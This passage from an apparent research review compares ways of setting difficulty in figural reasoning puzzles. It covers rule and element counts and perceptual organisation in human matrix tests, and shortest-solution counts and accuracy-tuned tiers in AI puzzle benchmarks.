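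Blum and Holling (2018), in *Automatic Generation of Figural Analogies With the IMak Package*, estimated such weights for a free generator of 2×2 puzzles. Every IMak puzzle uses the same figure, a broken circle with a bent line inside it, a trapezium on its edge and a dot. The rules turn, reflect or move these parts, or remove a segment of the line. From 307 people's answers to 23 items, they estimated a weight of 1.55 for a short counterclockwise turn of the main shape, 0.61 for removing a segment, 0.36 for moving the dot and 0.11 for a long turn of the trapezium.

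An item that combines the turn of the main shape with a missing segment therefore has a predicted difficulty of 1.55 + 0.61 = 2.16, while one that combines the dot with the trapezium has 0.36 + 0.11 = 0.47. Someone with a 50 percent chance of solving the easier item would have about a 16 percent chance of solving the harder one. A generator that sets difficulty by counting rules would rate the two items as equally difficult, because each has two rules and every rule gets the same weight.

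### The calibration of MaRs-IB

The most thorough test of simple counts is the calibration of MaRs-IB by Zorowitz and colleagues. An earlier study of the bank had given everyone the items in the same order, with eight minutes in total, so the later items got few answers, many from people who were rushing. Zorowitz and colleagues instead gave each person 16 items and allowed 30 seconds per item. They recruited adults in the United States online, and 1,501 remained after they excluded people who guessed rapidly or didn't respond.

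The study used 64 of the bank's puzzles, which it calls templates. Each template had six clones, one for each combination of three shape sets and two distractor types, for a total of 384. About 62 people answered each clone. On average, people solved 9.6 of their 16 items.

The statistical model extends the linear logistic one to clones:

difficulty = average + elements + rules + template remainder + distractor type + clone remainder

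The template remainder is the part of a puzzle's difficulty that its counts don't predict, and the clone remainder is the equivalent for one version of the puzzle. Zorowitz and colleagues also included average response time because it makes the other estimates more precise, although designers can't set it.

The average difficulty was 0.177. Each extra element added 0.579 to an item's difficulty and each extra rule added 0.514, but the gap between these two effects was too small to distinguish from chance. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether elements or rules matter more. Zorowitz and colleagues could estimate the two effects separately because the number of elements and the number of rules are almost unrelated across the MaRs-IB templates. This would be impossible in a test whose harder items have more of both.

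These weights translate into accuracy through the formula with a guessing rate of 0.25. For a person of average ability (θ = 0) and an item of average difficulty, with discrimination set to 1, the expected accuracy is

0.25 + 0.75 × 1 / (1 + e^0.177) = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.456 ≈ 0.59

One more rule raises the difficulty to 0.177 + 0.514 = 0.691, which gives

0.25 + 0.75 × 1 / (1 + e^0.691) = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.334 ≈ 0.50

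The extra rule therefore lowers the average person's accuracy by about nine percentage points. A second extra rule would lower it to 42 percent and a third to 36 percent, with the drops shrinking as accuracy approaches the guessing rate. A rule adds the same amount to the difficulty scale for everyone, but it lowers scores most for people near the average. The first extra rule takes someone two standard deviations above the average from 90 to 84 percent, and someone two standard deviations below it from 33 to 30 percent.

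Together, the two counts explain 67.6 percent of the variance in difficulty across the 64 templates. Rules alone explain 40.6 percent and elements alone 29.5 percent. This is a good result for two numbers that a generator can set directly. However, these figures are for each template's average difficulty over its six versions, and a test taker sees only one version.

### Clones that are not equally hard

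Across the 384 clones, the same counts explain only 38.6 percent of the variance. Clones of one template share these counts, so the counts can't explain any difference among them.

Some of the difference comes from the distractors. Clones whose wrong answers are small variations on the right one were harder by 1.105 than clones whose wrong answers need only share a feature with it. Accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower, roughly the effect of two extra rules. Adding distractor type to the two counts raises the explained variance across clones to 52.0 percent. The earlier study of MaRs-IB found no such effect, which Zorowitz and colleagues attribute to its having far fewer answers per clone.

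The choice of shapes also affects difficulty. Two clones with the same counts and type of distractor but different shapes still differed in difficulty by 0.705 on average, more than the average effect of adding a rule. For an average person and an average item, an increase of that size lowers accuracy from 59 to 47 percent. Zorowitz and colleagues estimate that 35.1 percent of the variance across clones is unexplained. They suspect that perceptual features cause it, but could not identify which ones.

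Sampling error can't explain all of this. With 62 answers per clone, the observed solve rate has a standard error of about 6 points, so some clones will appear to differ by chance. But the statistical model accounts for that, and including a separate remainder for each clone improved its predictions of answers to clones it had not been fitted to.

The result contradicts an assumption behind many generators. MatrixDeveloper, a program that produces 4×4 matrices, picks the colour, shape and number of symbols at random. Jendryczko, Scharfen and Holling (2019), in *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects*, describe these as incidentals that have no effect on item properties. MatrixDeveloper's symbols may well be more alike than those in MaRs-IB, but this needs to be checked with data.

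When clones of the same item differ in difficulty, people who get different versions of a test may not get equally hard ones. Zorowitz and colleagues addressed this by using each clone's measured difficulty to assemble three short tests of 12 items and two long tests of 24, which they gave to 600 new people. Average scores were 7.9, 8.2 and 7.9 on the short tests and 15.9 and 15.6 on the long ones, so the versions of each length were about equally hard. The calibration had predicted 7.7 and 14.4 for people of average ability. This method worked because people had already tried every clone. A generator that makes a new item for each person has no such measurements and can only use the counts of elements and rules.

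The difficulty scale also measures more than reasoning. The best solvers slowed down markedly on harder items, while the weakest spent about the same time on every item. Zorowitz and colleagues suggest that good performance partly reflects a willingness to keep trying. An extra rule may therefore lower scores partly because some people give up sooner. Their participants were also fairly young and well educated. The analysis treated all rules alike, although a change of colour may be easier to spot than a change of position.

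### Rule counts in other tests

Pallentin and colleagues' HeiQ has 24 items with two rules and 24 with three. The 683 participants solved 63.2 percent of the two-rule items and 48.9 percent of the three-rule items. The difference is in the expected direction, but the three-rule items always came second, when people were more tired but also more practised. The design can't separate these influences from the effect of the extra rule.

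Missing answers also complicate the comparison. People skipped or rushed an average of 0.17 items in the first half and 1.23 in the second, and those tested in the laboratory sometimes ran out of time. The headline figures count skipped, rushed and unreached items as failures. If each item's solve rate includes only the people who answered it, the average is 63.5 percent for two rules and 53.2 percent for three, so the gap shrinks from 14 points to 10. The smaller gap is still uncertain, because the people who kept answering may differ in ability from those who stopped.

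Items with the same number of rules also varied widely in difficulty. Solve rates ranged from 28 to 93 percent for two-rule items and from 24 to 76 percent for three-rule items. Five of the three-rule items were easier than the average two-rule item.

The kind of rule explains some of this spread. Each of HeiQ's distractors breaks a known combination of rules, so Pallentin and colleagues could score every rule separately. People chose an option that obeyed the identity rule 92 percent of the time and the addition rule 82 percent of the time. The figures fell to 63 percent for intersection and 62 percent for exclusive union, for which guessing would give about 50 percent.

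Counts predict difficulty imperfectly even in tests without distractors, so distractors can't be the only reason. In DESIGMA, a commercial test, people build the missing cell from a set of parts. *Development and Validation of the Open Matrices Item Bank* (Koch, Spinath and colleagues, 2022) reports that the number of rules was the strongest known predictor of difficulty in DESIGMA, but the correlation had an absolute value of only 0.49, so it explained about 24 percent of the variance.

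Koch and colleagues created 220 new items in the same format and gave them to 2,561 applicants to German medical schools. Each applicant worked on 28 items. Items with more rules tended to be harder, with a correlation of 0.53. Their difficulty estimates are given below, with higher values meaning harder.

| Rules | Average difficulty | Easiest item | Hardest item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.87 | −8.98 | 1.43 |
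| 2 | −0.30 | −2.25 | 1.44 |
| 3 | −0.16 | −1.12 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 0.24 | −0.12 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 2.41 |

Average difficulty rises with every added rule, but the second rule makes a large difference and the third hardly any. One extremely easy one-rule item exaggerates the increase from one rule to two, though without it the one-rule average would still be about −1.5. The ranges overlap so much that the hardest one-rule item was harder than the average five-rule item.

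When Koch and colleagues gave each of the six kinds of rule its own weight, the explained variance rose from 28 percent, using the count alone, to 34 percent. Exclusive union had the largest weight (0.77), followed by intersection (0.68). These were also the hardest rules in HeiQ, which used different people, pictures and ways of answering, so a generator could reasonably treat them as harder than addition. Medical school applicants probably vary less in ability than the general population, so the exact weights may differ in other groups.

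The results for IMak are similar. The number of rules correlated at −0.60 with the share of correct answers and at 0.83 with response time. Since every IMak puzzle contains the same parts, extra elements can't explain these correlations. When nine specific rules were weighted separately, predicted difficulty correlated at 0.74 with the Rasch estimates, or 55 percent of the variance. Blum and Holling cite correlations of 0.71 from an earlier study of 25 generated matrices and 0.94 for 200 generated mental rotation items, so prediction can be much better with a more uniform task.

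Difficulty weights from one study may not hold in the next. Blum and Holling compared theirs with results from similar puzzles that other people had solved on paper. Most weights were fairly stable, but turning the trapezium was among the hardest rules on paper, with weights between 1.27 and 1.61. In the IMak data, the same three turns had weights of 0.36, −0.26 and 0.11. A negative weight would mean that adding the rule made the item easier. A designer who relied on the paper weights would therefore have overestimated the difficulty of these items. The extra line that IMak draws inside the main shape might have helped people orient themselves, and the IMak test was also online, but Blum and Holling found neither explanation convincing because only this kind of rule changed.

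### Do the contributions add up?

The linear logistic model assumes that each feature adds a fixed amount of difficulty, whatever else the item contains. The theory of Carpenter, Just and Shell seems to imply something different. If a solver must find every rule and also remember it, the chance of solving the item should be the product of the chances of completing each part:

P(correct) = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₖ

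The two assumptions lead to different predictions for items with more rules. Suppose a person has an 80 percent chance of solving an item with one rule and a 64 percent chance with two. If the chances multiply, a third equally hard rule lowers the chance to 51 percent and a fourth lowers it to 41 percent. If each rule instead adds a fixed amount to the difficulty scale, the chances are 44 percent with three rules and 26 percent with four.

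Preuß and Preckel compared the two approaches on a test of 4×4 matrices. Most of their 633 participants came from schools and clubs for the intellectually gifted in Germany. The Q-matrix listed five rules and four design features, such as whether figures overlap and whether several rules apply to one figure. Of the 26 items, 18 fitted the Rasch model well enough for the comparison.

The additive model's predicted difficulties correlated at 0.91 with the measured ones, compared with 0.70 for the multiplicative model. When Preuß and Preckel compared the predictions with results from a separate group that took the test online, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.73. In ordinary regressions, they also found that interactions between rules and design features explained nothing noticeable beyond the separate effects.

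The correlation of 0.91 probably overstates how well the additive model would predict new items. It is based on nine features and only 18 items, and in an ordinary regression nine random predictors would explain about half the variance among 18 items by chance. The online group's results don't remove this problem, because that group solved the same items.

The comparison between the models also doesn't isolate the effect of their different assumptions, because their estimation methods differ too. The multiplicative method looks unstable. When Preuß and Preckel ran it with equal and with varying discrimination, the two rankings of the features had a correlation of just 0.01. They acknowledge this weakness but, given the regressions, think it unlikely to explain the whole result. The test also did not combine every rule with every design feature. Finally, participants studied explanations of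 all the rules beforehand, and people who have to discover the rules themselves might show a different pattern.

Even taken at face value, the study supports only the narrow claim that a designer can add up weights without correcting for each combination. It doesn't show that people can solve an item without finding all its rules. Preuß and Preckel describe each feature as lowering the chance of success by a relatively fixed amount, but the model adds difficulties, not probabilities. An impossibly hard rule makes the whole item impossible under either model.

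An extra element does not always add the same amount of difficulty. In *Adaptive reasoning*, Bethell-Fox, Lohman and Snow (1984) found that the effect of the number of elements on the difficulty of geometric analogies depended on the number of answer options, especially for people with lower reasoning ability.

### When the same count is harder to see

Counts of elements and rules leave out how the generator arranges the elements in the picture, which psychologists call perceptual organisation. A circle and a square are easy to tell apart when they are side by side. If they overlap or merge into one outline, the solver first has to separate them, even though the number of elements and rules is unchanged. The psychologist Susan Embretson, whose generator ITEMGEN was among the first for matrices, added overlay, fusion and distortion of figures to her model of difficulty because the theory of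 Carpenter, Just and Shell had left out this step.

Elements can also group misleadingly without touching. Suppose each cell contains a circle and a square, and each shape moves according to its own rule. If the circle is always black and the square always white, colour helps the solver follow them. If the black shape is the circle in one cell and the square in the next, matching by colour pairs the wrong shapes. The psychologist Ricardo Primi calls items with helpful cues harmonic and those with conflicting cues nonharmonic. Yang and colleagues explain that a generator can make a harmonic item nonharmonic by changing attributes so that the wrong elements seem to belong together.

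In most tests, items with many rules also have crowded pictures, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Primi (2002), in *Complexity of geometric inductive reasoning tasks*, built two matrix tests that independently varied the number of figures, the number of rules, the complexity of the rules and the perceptual organisation. Perceptual organisation had the strongest effect on difficulty, followed by the amount of information (the numbers of figures and rules). These results are better evidence than a correlation across existing items because the experiment varied each factor separately.

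Experiments with layout support the same conclusion. In *Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood*, O'Brien, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) tested 115 children aged six to ten on 2×2 puzzles with three features to work out. In the combined version, each cell showed one figure with all three features attached to a small circle. In the separated version, each feature had its own small matrix. The children drew their answers, so they could finish one feature before starting the next and had less to remember. They did better in the separated version, although the number of features was the same.

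Duncan and colleagues had used this design with adults in *Complexity and compositionality in fluid intelligence*. People with low fluid intelligence did poorly on the combined puzzles, but most of their errors disappeared when the features were shown separately. In the children's study, those with lower fluid intelligence did not benefit more from the separation than the others. Both experiments suggest that much of the difficulty lies in splitting a figure into parts that can be dealt with one at a time, which a separated layout does for the solver.

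Wang and Su's tests on people confirm that irrelevant variation makes items harder. Their generated matrices without irrelevant variation were about as difficult as those with the same number of rules in Raven's advanced test. Yang and colleagues report that adding irrelevant variation made the matrices much harder. The number of rules stayed the same, but solvers had to work out which changes to ignore.

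Perceptual organisation may therefore explain much of the difficulty that the counts don't explain. Koch and colleagues mention a study whose predictors included perceptual organisation and the amount of information, and together explained 87 percent of the variance. In Preuß and Preckel's additive model, overlap and fusion contributed more to difficulty than any of the rules. However, one version of their multiplicative model placed the same features among the easiest, so this ranking is uncertain.

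How confusing a picture looks is harder to turn into a generator setting than a count of elements or rules. Yang and colleagues note that researchers define this property differently and that it may not be a single dimension. GeomGen, a generator by Arendasy, reduces it to two layouts. In one, the elements change in appearance but keep the same number and positions. In the other, their number and positions change but their appearance stays the same. This is easy to program, but it covers only a small part of what can make a picture confusing.

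Designers also disagree about whether to make items harder with visual features such as overlapping figures. Preuß and Preckel recommend such features for difficult tests and expect them to do little harm to what the test measures. Primi's interpretation supports them, because he links the effect to controlled attention and the selection of relevant information, which he regards as central to fluid intelligence. Koch and colleagues instead chose simple, clearly distinct shapes so that differences in visual perception would not affect the scores. Preuß and Preckel also suggest that overlapping figures may draw on visual and spatial abilities that the rules do not. If so, a test made hard by crowded pictures would rank people somewhat differently from one made hard by extra rules, even if their items had the same measured difficulty.

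## Setting difficulty for AI models: counted steps and measured accuracy

Designers of tests for AI models mostly set difficulty by counting some feature of the item, as designers of human tests do. Trying hundreds of new items on a model costs less than trying them on people, so designers can also keep adjusting the generator until the model solves the desired share of them.

### What designers count

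The simplest measure of difficulty is the size of a puzzle's grid. In *PuzzleCraft*, Jeddi, Karaimer and colleagues (2025) cut photographs into tiles and train a model to put them back in order. A 2×2 jigsaw has 24 possible arrangements, and a 3×3 jigsaw has 362,880. In another of their puzzles, a program rotates a photograph and the model has to name the angle. The number of angles to choose from sets the difficulty.

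Both parameters also change the score expected from guessing. Adding angles lowers the chance level, just as adding answer options does. The jigsaws give partial credit for each correctly placed tile. A random arrangement places one tile correctly on average, whatever the grid size, so it scores 25 percent on four tiles but 11 percent on nine. Part of any drop in scores on larger puzzles therefore comes from the lower chance level rather than from harder reasoning.

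Other generators set difficulty by the number of objects. *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Zhu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) uses Onet, a game in which the player clears a board by removing pairs of identical fruit. Easy boards have 4 to 6 pairs, and hard boards have 12 to 16.

Designers usually measure the difficulty of a planning puzzle by the smallest number of steps that solves it. A program can find this number with breadth-first search, which lists every position reachable in one step, then in two steps, and so on. The first list that contains a solved position gives the minimum.

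Some designers combine several counts. *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses SPaRC, a set of 1,000 puzzles in which the solver draws a line across a grid from a start to an end. Symbols on the grid restrict the line. For example, it may have to pass through every dot or separate stones of different colours. The difficulty score is a weighted sum of the number of rule types, the number of cells with a symbol, the symbol density, the grid size and an estimate of how much the rules interact. The designers rescale this sum to levels from 1 to 5. A large board with few symbols can get the same score as a small, crowded one, although the two may be hard for different reasons.

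### Levels set by the shortest solution

*MENTISOCULI* (Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) sets the difficulty of five picture tasks by the minimum number of steps needed to solve them. In Form Board, the solver picks the pieces that together fill an outline. In Hinge Folding, the solver works out how to turn each joint in a chain of shapes so that the chain forms a given outline. In Paper Fold, the solver works out where the holes in a folded and punched sheet will appear after unfolding. In Rush Hour, the solver moves cars to let a red car leave a car park, and in Sliding Puzzle, the solver restores a photograph by sliding its tiles. Each task has five levels, from one step to five, with 30 items per level.

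The generators are designed to limit other sources of difficulty. All levels of Sliding Puzzle use the same photographs, so no level has pictures that are easier to recognise. The program scrambles each photograph with legal moves and then solves the scrambled puzzle, because some scrambling moves may cancel out. The Rush Hour generator discards layouts that would stop working if the cars were slightly larger, because a solver could not tell by eye whether two cars would collide.

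Zeller and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, along with several models that draw pictures while they reason. Accuracy fell in all five tasks as the level rose, and at Level 5 every model scored at or below chance. Even at Level 1, only Gemini 3 Pro reliably beat chance on tasks other than Form Board. These models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

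Scores below chance on Rush Hour and Sliding Puzzle are less bad than they seem. The chance level for these puzzles is the probability that six random moves reach a solved position at any point. The models often stopped after fewer moves, so they had fewer opportunities to solve the puzzle by luck.

Accuracy still fell with each level after training. A Qwen2.5-VL model trained on 200 Rush Hour items per level solved 100, 93, 43, 40 and 17 percent of the test items at Levels 1 to 5. With 30 test items per level, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 9 points. The gap between Levels 3 and 4 is a single item, but the overall decline is much too large to be due to chance.

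However, the number of steps cannot be the main reason for the low scores on Rush Hour. When Zeller and colleagues replaced the picture with a list of every car's position, size and direction, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did about as well as people who saw the picture. The people were five doctoral students, two of whom co-wrote the study. They had 30 seconds per item and still solved over 60 percent at Level 5. The puzzles took the same minimum number of steps in both formats, but with the list the models no longer had to see where the cars were and which of them would collide.

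### The same steps in a clearer picture

Zhu and colleagues tested newer models on longer plans. Each of their six tasks has 20 easy, 30 medium and 50 hard puzzles, sorted by the length of the shortest solution. Besides Onet, the tasks include mazes, a car park puzzle much like Rush Hour, and Sokoban, in which a figure pushes a box to a target. In another, Path, the solver lists the letters along a route. For some runs, they drew a grid with coordinates over the picture. The table gives the percentage of easy, medium and hard puzzles that two of the models solved.

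| Task | Shortest solution | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.6-Plus | Qwen3.6-Plus with grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1–6, 7–17, 18–30 | 100, 83, 74 | 70, 3, 0 | 100, 100, 98 |
| Sokoban | 1–8, 10–16, 20–39 | 40, 3, 2 | 30, 3, 2 | 100, 87, 58 |
| Path | 2–5, 8–14, 18–25 | 80, 47, 16 | 60, 23, 4 | 95, 63, 10 |
| Onet | 4–6, 7–10, 12–16 | 100, 83, 32 | 75, 70, 46 | 100, 93, 58 |
| Car park | 1–5, 8–16, 18–34 | 85, 90, 20 | 70, 17, 0 | 100, 90, 18 |

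Within a task, accuracy nearly always fell as solutions got longer. The one exception in the table is GPT-5.4 on the car park puzzles, which solved 17 of the 20 easy ones (85%) and 27 of the 30 medium ones (90%), a difference that could easily be chance. In the tasks with moves, only plans of the minimum length count as correct, so a model that solves a long puzzle with a small detour gets no credit. This probably makes the decline steeper.

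The number of steps predicts very little about differences in accuracy between tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 74 percent of mazes that need at least 18 moves but only 3 percent of Sokoban puzzles that need 10 to 16. A Sokoban player can push a box but not pull it, so one wrong push into a corner makes the puzzle unsolvable, whereas a maze player can reverse a wrong turn. The definition of a step is also arbitrary. The car park generator counts each one-cell slide as a step, so moving a car three cells takes three steps. Counting the whole slide as one step would put some of the same puzzles in a lower tier.

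The grid affected Qwen3.6-Plus's accuracy far more than the number of steps did. It raised the model's accuracy on the hard mazes from 0 to 98 percent, although the mazes and their shortest paths stayed the same. Without the grid, a designer would have concluded that the model cannot plan more than about six moves ahead. The grid helped less in Klotski, a sliding-block puzzle, where the model's scores rose from 35, 0 and 0 percent to only 70, 3 and 0 percent, so most of the difficulty there must come from something other than reading positions.

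Kaesberg and colleagues found a similar result when they redrew SPaRC's boards with a coordinate in every cell and words in place of symbols. The accuracy of the largest model they tested, Qwen 3.5 397B, rose from 14.4 to 48.4 percent. Across all seven models, the share of paths that joined the right start and end rose from 12 to about 90 percent. Accuracy on the redrawn boards still fell with each difficulty level, so the weighted sum ranked the puzzles sensibly, but it did not account for a large part of what made them hard.

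Small changes to the drawing also affected accuracy, in ways that counting rules or cells would not predict. When Kaesberg and colleagues added grid lines and a blank margin for coordinate labels, accuracy for the same Qwen model dropped from 14.4 to 4.4 percent. It rose to 16.8 percent when they printed the labels in the margin. With the margin blank, the models placed the start or end one cell off far more often, so they seem to have treated the margin as part of the board.

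### Tuning the generator to a model

Choi and colleagues reverse the usual procedure in NOLLI, their set of 15 puzzle types. They first choose how often a model should succeed, then look for generator settings that produce that success rate. Their puzzles are mostly text, but the method would also work for pictures.

1. They choose a reference model, whose accuracy will define difficulty, and fix its settings. Theirs is Google's Gemini 3 Flash at medium reasoning effort.
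2. They set a target band for each of three tiers. The targets are 75 percent correct for Easy, 50 percent for Medium and 25 percent for Hard, each plus or minus 10 points.
3. For each type of puzzle, they pick the settings that might affect difficulty and generate 100 items per tier.
4. They run the reference model on these items and compare its accuracy with the bands.
5. They change the settings and repeat the test until every tier is in its band and neighbouring tiers are at least 10 points apart.

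The last condition is needed because the bands almost touch. Without it, an Easy tier at 65 percent and a Medium tier at 60 percent would both pass.

In sudoku, the grid is always nine by nine, and the main setting is the number of given digits. Gemini 3 Flash solved 81 percent of the English puzzles with 41 given digits, 52 percent with 38 and 23 percent with 33. Removing eight digits moved a puzzle from Easy to Hard.

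Ten of the 15 types exist in both English and Korean, which makes 25 tasks and 75 tiers. Of these, 72 ended up in their bands, but 51 of them were tuned until they did. The other 24 tiers are a fairer test because they are Korean translations that reuse the settings found for English. Of those, 21 landed in their bands and three were too easy by 2 to 7 points.

Choi and colleagues also tested the settings on new items, generating 50 per tier for eight tasks and giving them to the same reference model. In all eight tasks, Easy remained easier than Medium, and Medium easier than Hard. Accuracy stayed within the band for 20 of the 24 tiers and missed it by at most 7 points in the others, and 7 points is roughly one standard error for 50 items. The procedure itself also produces a little drift, since some settings will pass only because the model happened to do well or badly on their first 100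 items.

### Harder without being larger

After the tuning, Choi and colleagues checked whether the harder puzzles were also bigger. The most obvious measure of size grew from Easy to Hard in 8 of the 15 puzzle types, stayed the same or moved up and down in 5, and shrank in 2.

One of the two is an English cipher puzzle. The hidden text has 20 to 24 letters in the Easy tier and 6 to 10 in the Hard tier, but the Hard text has two layers of encryption instead of one, and accuracy falls from 75 to 23 percent. The other is a Korean kinship puzzle. The solver reads a conversation about a family photograph and names the relationship between two people. The chain of relations is four or five links long in the Easy tier and two or three in the Hard tier, but the number of irrelevant remarks rises from 15 to 112, and accuracy falls from 77 to 31 percent.

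Size may still affect difficulty, despite these results. The designers shortened the kinship chain and added the irrelevant remarks at the same time, so comparing the tiers can't isolate the effect of the shorter chain. The shorter chain may well have made the puzzles easier, but the remarks added more difficulty than it removed. "Size" is also ambiguous here, because the conversation became much longer while the chain became shorter. The comparison does show that a single measure isn't enough to judge difficulty when other settings change too. This agrees with the human results, in which matrices with equal numbers of rules varied widely in difficulty.

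### Changing the reference model

The order of the difficulty tiers largely carried over from Gemini 3 Flash to other models. Choi and colleagues tested 15 others, 12 of which solved more than 3 percent of the whole set. For these 12 models on 25 tasks, accuracy fell from Easy to Medium and again from Medium to Hard in 255 of the 300 model-task pairs, or 85 percent. Counting ties as well raises the share to 94 percent.

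The tiers' accuracy levels did not hold for GPT-5.5, which averaged 84.9 percent over all three tiers, close to the top of the band for Easy items. As models improve, the Hard tier becomes too easy, and the designers have to retune the generator. They plan to release any new tuning as a separate version, because scores from differently tuned tiers would not be comparable.

The order of the tiers can also be wrong for one type of puzzle. On the kinship puzzles, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 solved 59 percent of the Easy tier, 54 percent of the Medium tier and 77 percent of the Hard tier. Perhaps it was better at ignoring the irrelevant remarks and so benefited from the shorter chains. If so, the tiers were tuned to a weakness of Gemini 3 Flash rather than to a general source of difficulty.

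To test how much the choice of reference model matters, Choi and colleagues repeated the tuning for four tasks with two other models, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They reached the bands with both. In seven of the eight resulting sets, the tiers kept the same order of difficulty for all three models, but the percentages solved differed greatly. On English ciphers tuned to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, that model solved 82, 55 and 21 percent of the three tiers, while Gemini 3 Flash solved 73, 11 and 6 percent.

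The Korean cipher puzzles show that a tier can meet its accuracy band with hardly any items of the intended difficulty. Qwen3.5-27B solved none of the original puzzles in any tier. To reach the bands anyway, the designers added puzzles that only required reversing a string, which this model solved over 90 percent of the time. These made up 80 percent of the Easy tier, 54 percent of the Medium tier and 27 percent of the Hard tier. The model's accuracy was 75, 53 and 25 percent, almost exactly what it would score by solving nearly all the reversals and nothing else. Its Medium tier therefore consisted almost entirely of items that were either trivial or impossible for it. The designers used this mixture only for the comparison and describe it openly, but any generator that tunes average accuracy can produce the same result without anyone noticing.

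### What takes people long and what takes models long

Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) directly compared difficulty for people and models in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, using 100 puzzles, 20 from each of five families. In Arithmetic, the solver combines four numbers to make 24, and in Maze, the solver finds a shortest path. In the other three families, the solver places rooks on a chessboard so that none attacks another, finds a Minesweeper cell that is certainly safe or certainly a mine, or makes one legal entry in a small sudoku.

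The 104 people solved about 90 percent of the puzzles and the models solved nearly all of them, so accuracy would have been a poor measure of their difficulty. Wang and colleagues instead measured effort. They used the median response time on correct answers for people, and the median number of reasoning tokens (the word fragments a model produces before it answers) for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

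Within a family of puzzles, those that took people more effort also tended to take models more effort. The average correlation between people and a model was between 0.59 and 0.72, depending on the model, about as high as the correlation between two models. When the researchers pooled all 100 puzzles, the correlation between people and models became negative, between −0.51 and −0.32, but the correlation between models remained high, at 0.76 to 0.88.

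Such a reversal can occur when the families differ a lot in average effort. Suppose people need 40 and 50 seconds for two arithmetic puzzles and 10 and 15 seconds for two mazes, while a model uses 100 and 150 tokens for the arithmetic and 800 and 1,000 for the mazes. Within each pair, the model uses more tokens on the puzzle that takes people longer. Across all four puzzles, the relationship reverses because the arithmetic puzzles take people longer than the mazes but take the model fewer tokens. The real data follow this pattern. Arithmetic took people the most time but required the least effort from every model. Mazes required the most effort from the models but took people less time than average.

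One likely reason is that people see the walls of a maze at a glance, whereas a model has to work out the layout cell by cell. The large gains from drawing a grid on Zhu and colleagues' mazes fit this explanation, though neither study tested it directly. Response time and reasoning length are also not fully comparable. People could submit up to four answers and learned when one was wrong, while the models answered once.

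Reasoning length is a less reliable measure of difficulty when models fail. On Rush Hour, people took longer at higher levels, but Gemini 3 used no more tokens at Level 5 than at Level 3. By then it was mostly giving wrong answers, and the length of a failed attempt is weak evidence of how much work a correct one would take. Reasoning length also varies by model. On SPaRC, Qwen 3.5 27B went from about 31,000 tokens per puzzle at the easiest level to about 50,000 at the hardest, while four other models used under 6,000 at every level.

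A designer can thus reasonably use one difficulty ranking for people and models within a single type of puzzle. Across types, a common scale such as NOLLI's holds only for models, and perhaps only for those similar to the reference model. A maze and an arithmetic puzzle both rated Medium on that scale could differ greatly in difficulty for a person.

### Fixed counts or measured accuracy

The main advantage of counting steps is that the count doesn't change when new models appear, so results from different years are comparable. If accuracy falls as the number of steps rises while the drawing stays the same, the designer also learns something about planning. When tiers are instead tuned to measured accuracy, a fall from 75 to 25 percent between two of them doesn't provide this information, because the designer chose those percentages.

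Unlike step counts, accuracy bands reflect every source of difficulty, including those the designer didn't think of. If a blank margin makes a board hard to read, the reference model's score will fall, and the tuning will compensate. But the score doesn't identify the source of the difficulty. A picture puzzle could be placed in the Hard tier because of its margin, even if its rules are very simple.

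Equal accuracy can hide quite different behaviour, even on the same kind of item. In an example from Jeddi and colleagues, a model attempts a six-option item eight times, and the correct answer is A. It might answer A once and B seven times, or answer A once and spread the other seven attempts over all five wrong options. Accuracy is 12.5 percent in both cases, but in the first something is leading the model to B, and in the second it is probably guessing.

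Their training method takes account of this by giving each item the weight

w = 4 × d × (1 − d) × √s

where *d* is the share of successful attempts and *s* measures how widely the answers are spread, from 0 for a single repeated answer to 1 for an even spread. The middle part is largest when the model succeeds half the time. The two example items get weights of about 0.20 and 0.43, so the one with varied answers counts about twice as much. The reference here is the model in training, and an item's difficulty changes as the model learns. That suits training, but a test needs a scale that stays put.

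Both methods can also introduce shortcuts. A testing procedure may reveal the step count, which gives the model information about the answer. Zhu and colleagues found that a common way of testing models that draw each intermediate position stops them after exactly the minimum number of moves. When the researchers let the models decide when to stop, the accuracy of one model, Show-o2, on the easy car park puzzles fell from 57 percent to zero.

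Accuracy bands can make the reference model's shortcuts part of the definition of difficulty. Suppose the model solves eight-option matrices by the counting strategy. Tuning items towards 75 percent accuracy will favour distractors that let counting succeed, while tuning towards 25 percent will favour distractors that make it fail. Accuracy would then fall from tier to tier even if the number of rules never changed, and a person who works out the rules from the grid might find all three tiers equally easy.

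NOLLI mostly avoids this shortcut because its solvers usually have to produce an answer rather than choose one. But the Medium and Hard Korean ciphers each draw their hidden texts from a pool of only about 300 compound nouns, so a model that decodes a few syllables might guess the rest from its vocabulary. The English ciphers hide random letters, which can't be guessed this way. Choi and colleagues tuned these puzzles separately for each language. If guessing made the Korean ciphers easier, this tuning would offset the advantage by making them harder in some other way, and the matching accuracies would conceal the advantage.

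For multiple-choice items, a designer can check for this problem by testing the reference model on every tier without the stem. If accuracy also falls from Easy to Hard in this test, the tiers differ partly in how well a shortcut works.

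## How wrong answers are built

The wrong answers largely determine how much of the reasoning a solver can skip. If a matrix has three rules but only one option contains the triangle that the shape rule requires, a solver who finds that rule can ignore the other two.

### What a distractor has to do

A distractor must be wrong, but a program that alters pictures can accidentally produce a second right answer. Kharlamova and colleagues make near misses for their spatial items by changing the scene, for example by rotating an object by the wrong angle or showing it from the wrong viewpoint. They rely on their validators to catch any that are right.

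A distractor should also be plausible. Pallentin and colleagues give examples of implausible ones. If the rule adds an element to every cell in the last column, an option with fewer elements than the middle column has is easy to dismiss. So is the only option with a circle when the others contain only triangles and squares. If three of an item's eight options are implausible, a test taker who rules them out and guesses among the other five succeeds 20 percent of the time instead of 12.5 percent.

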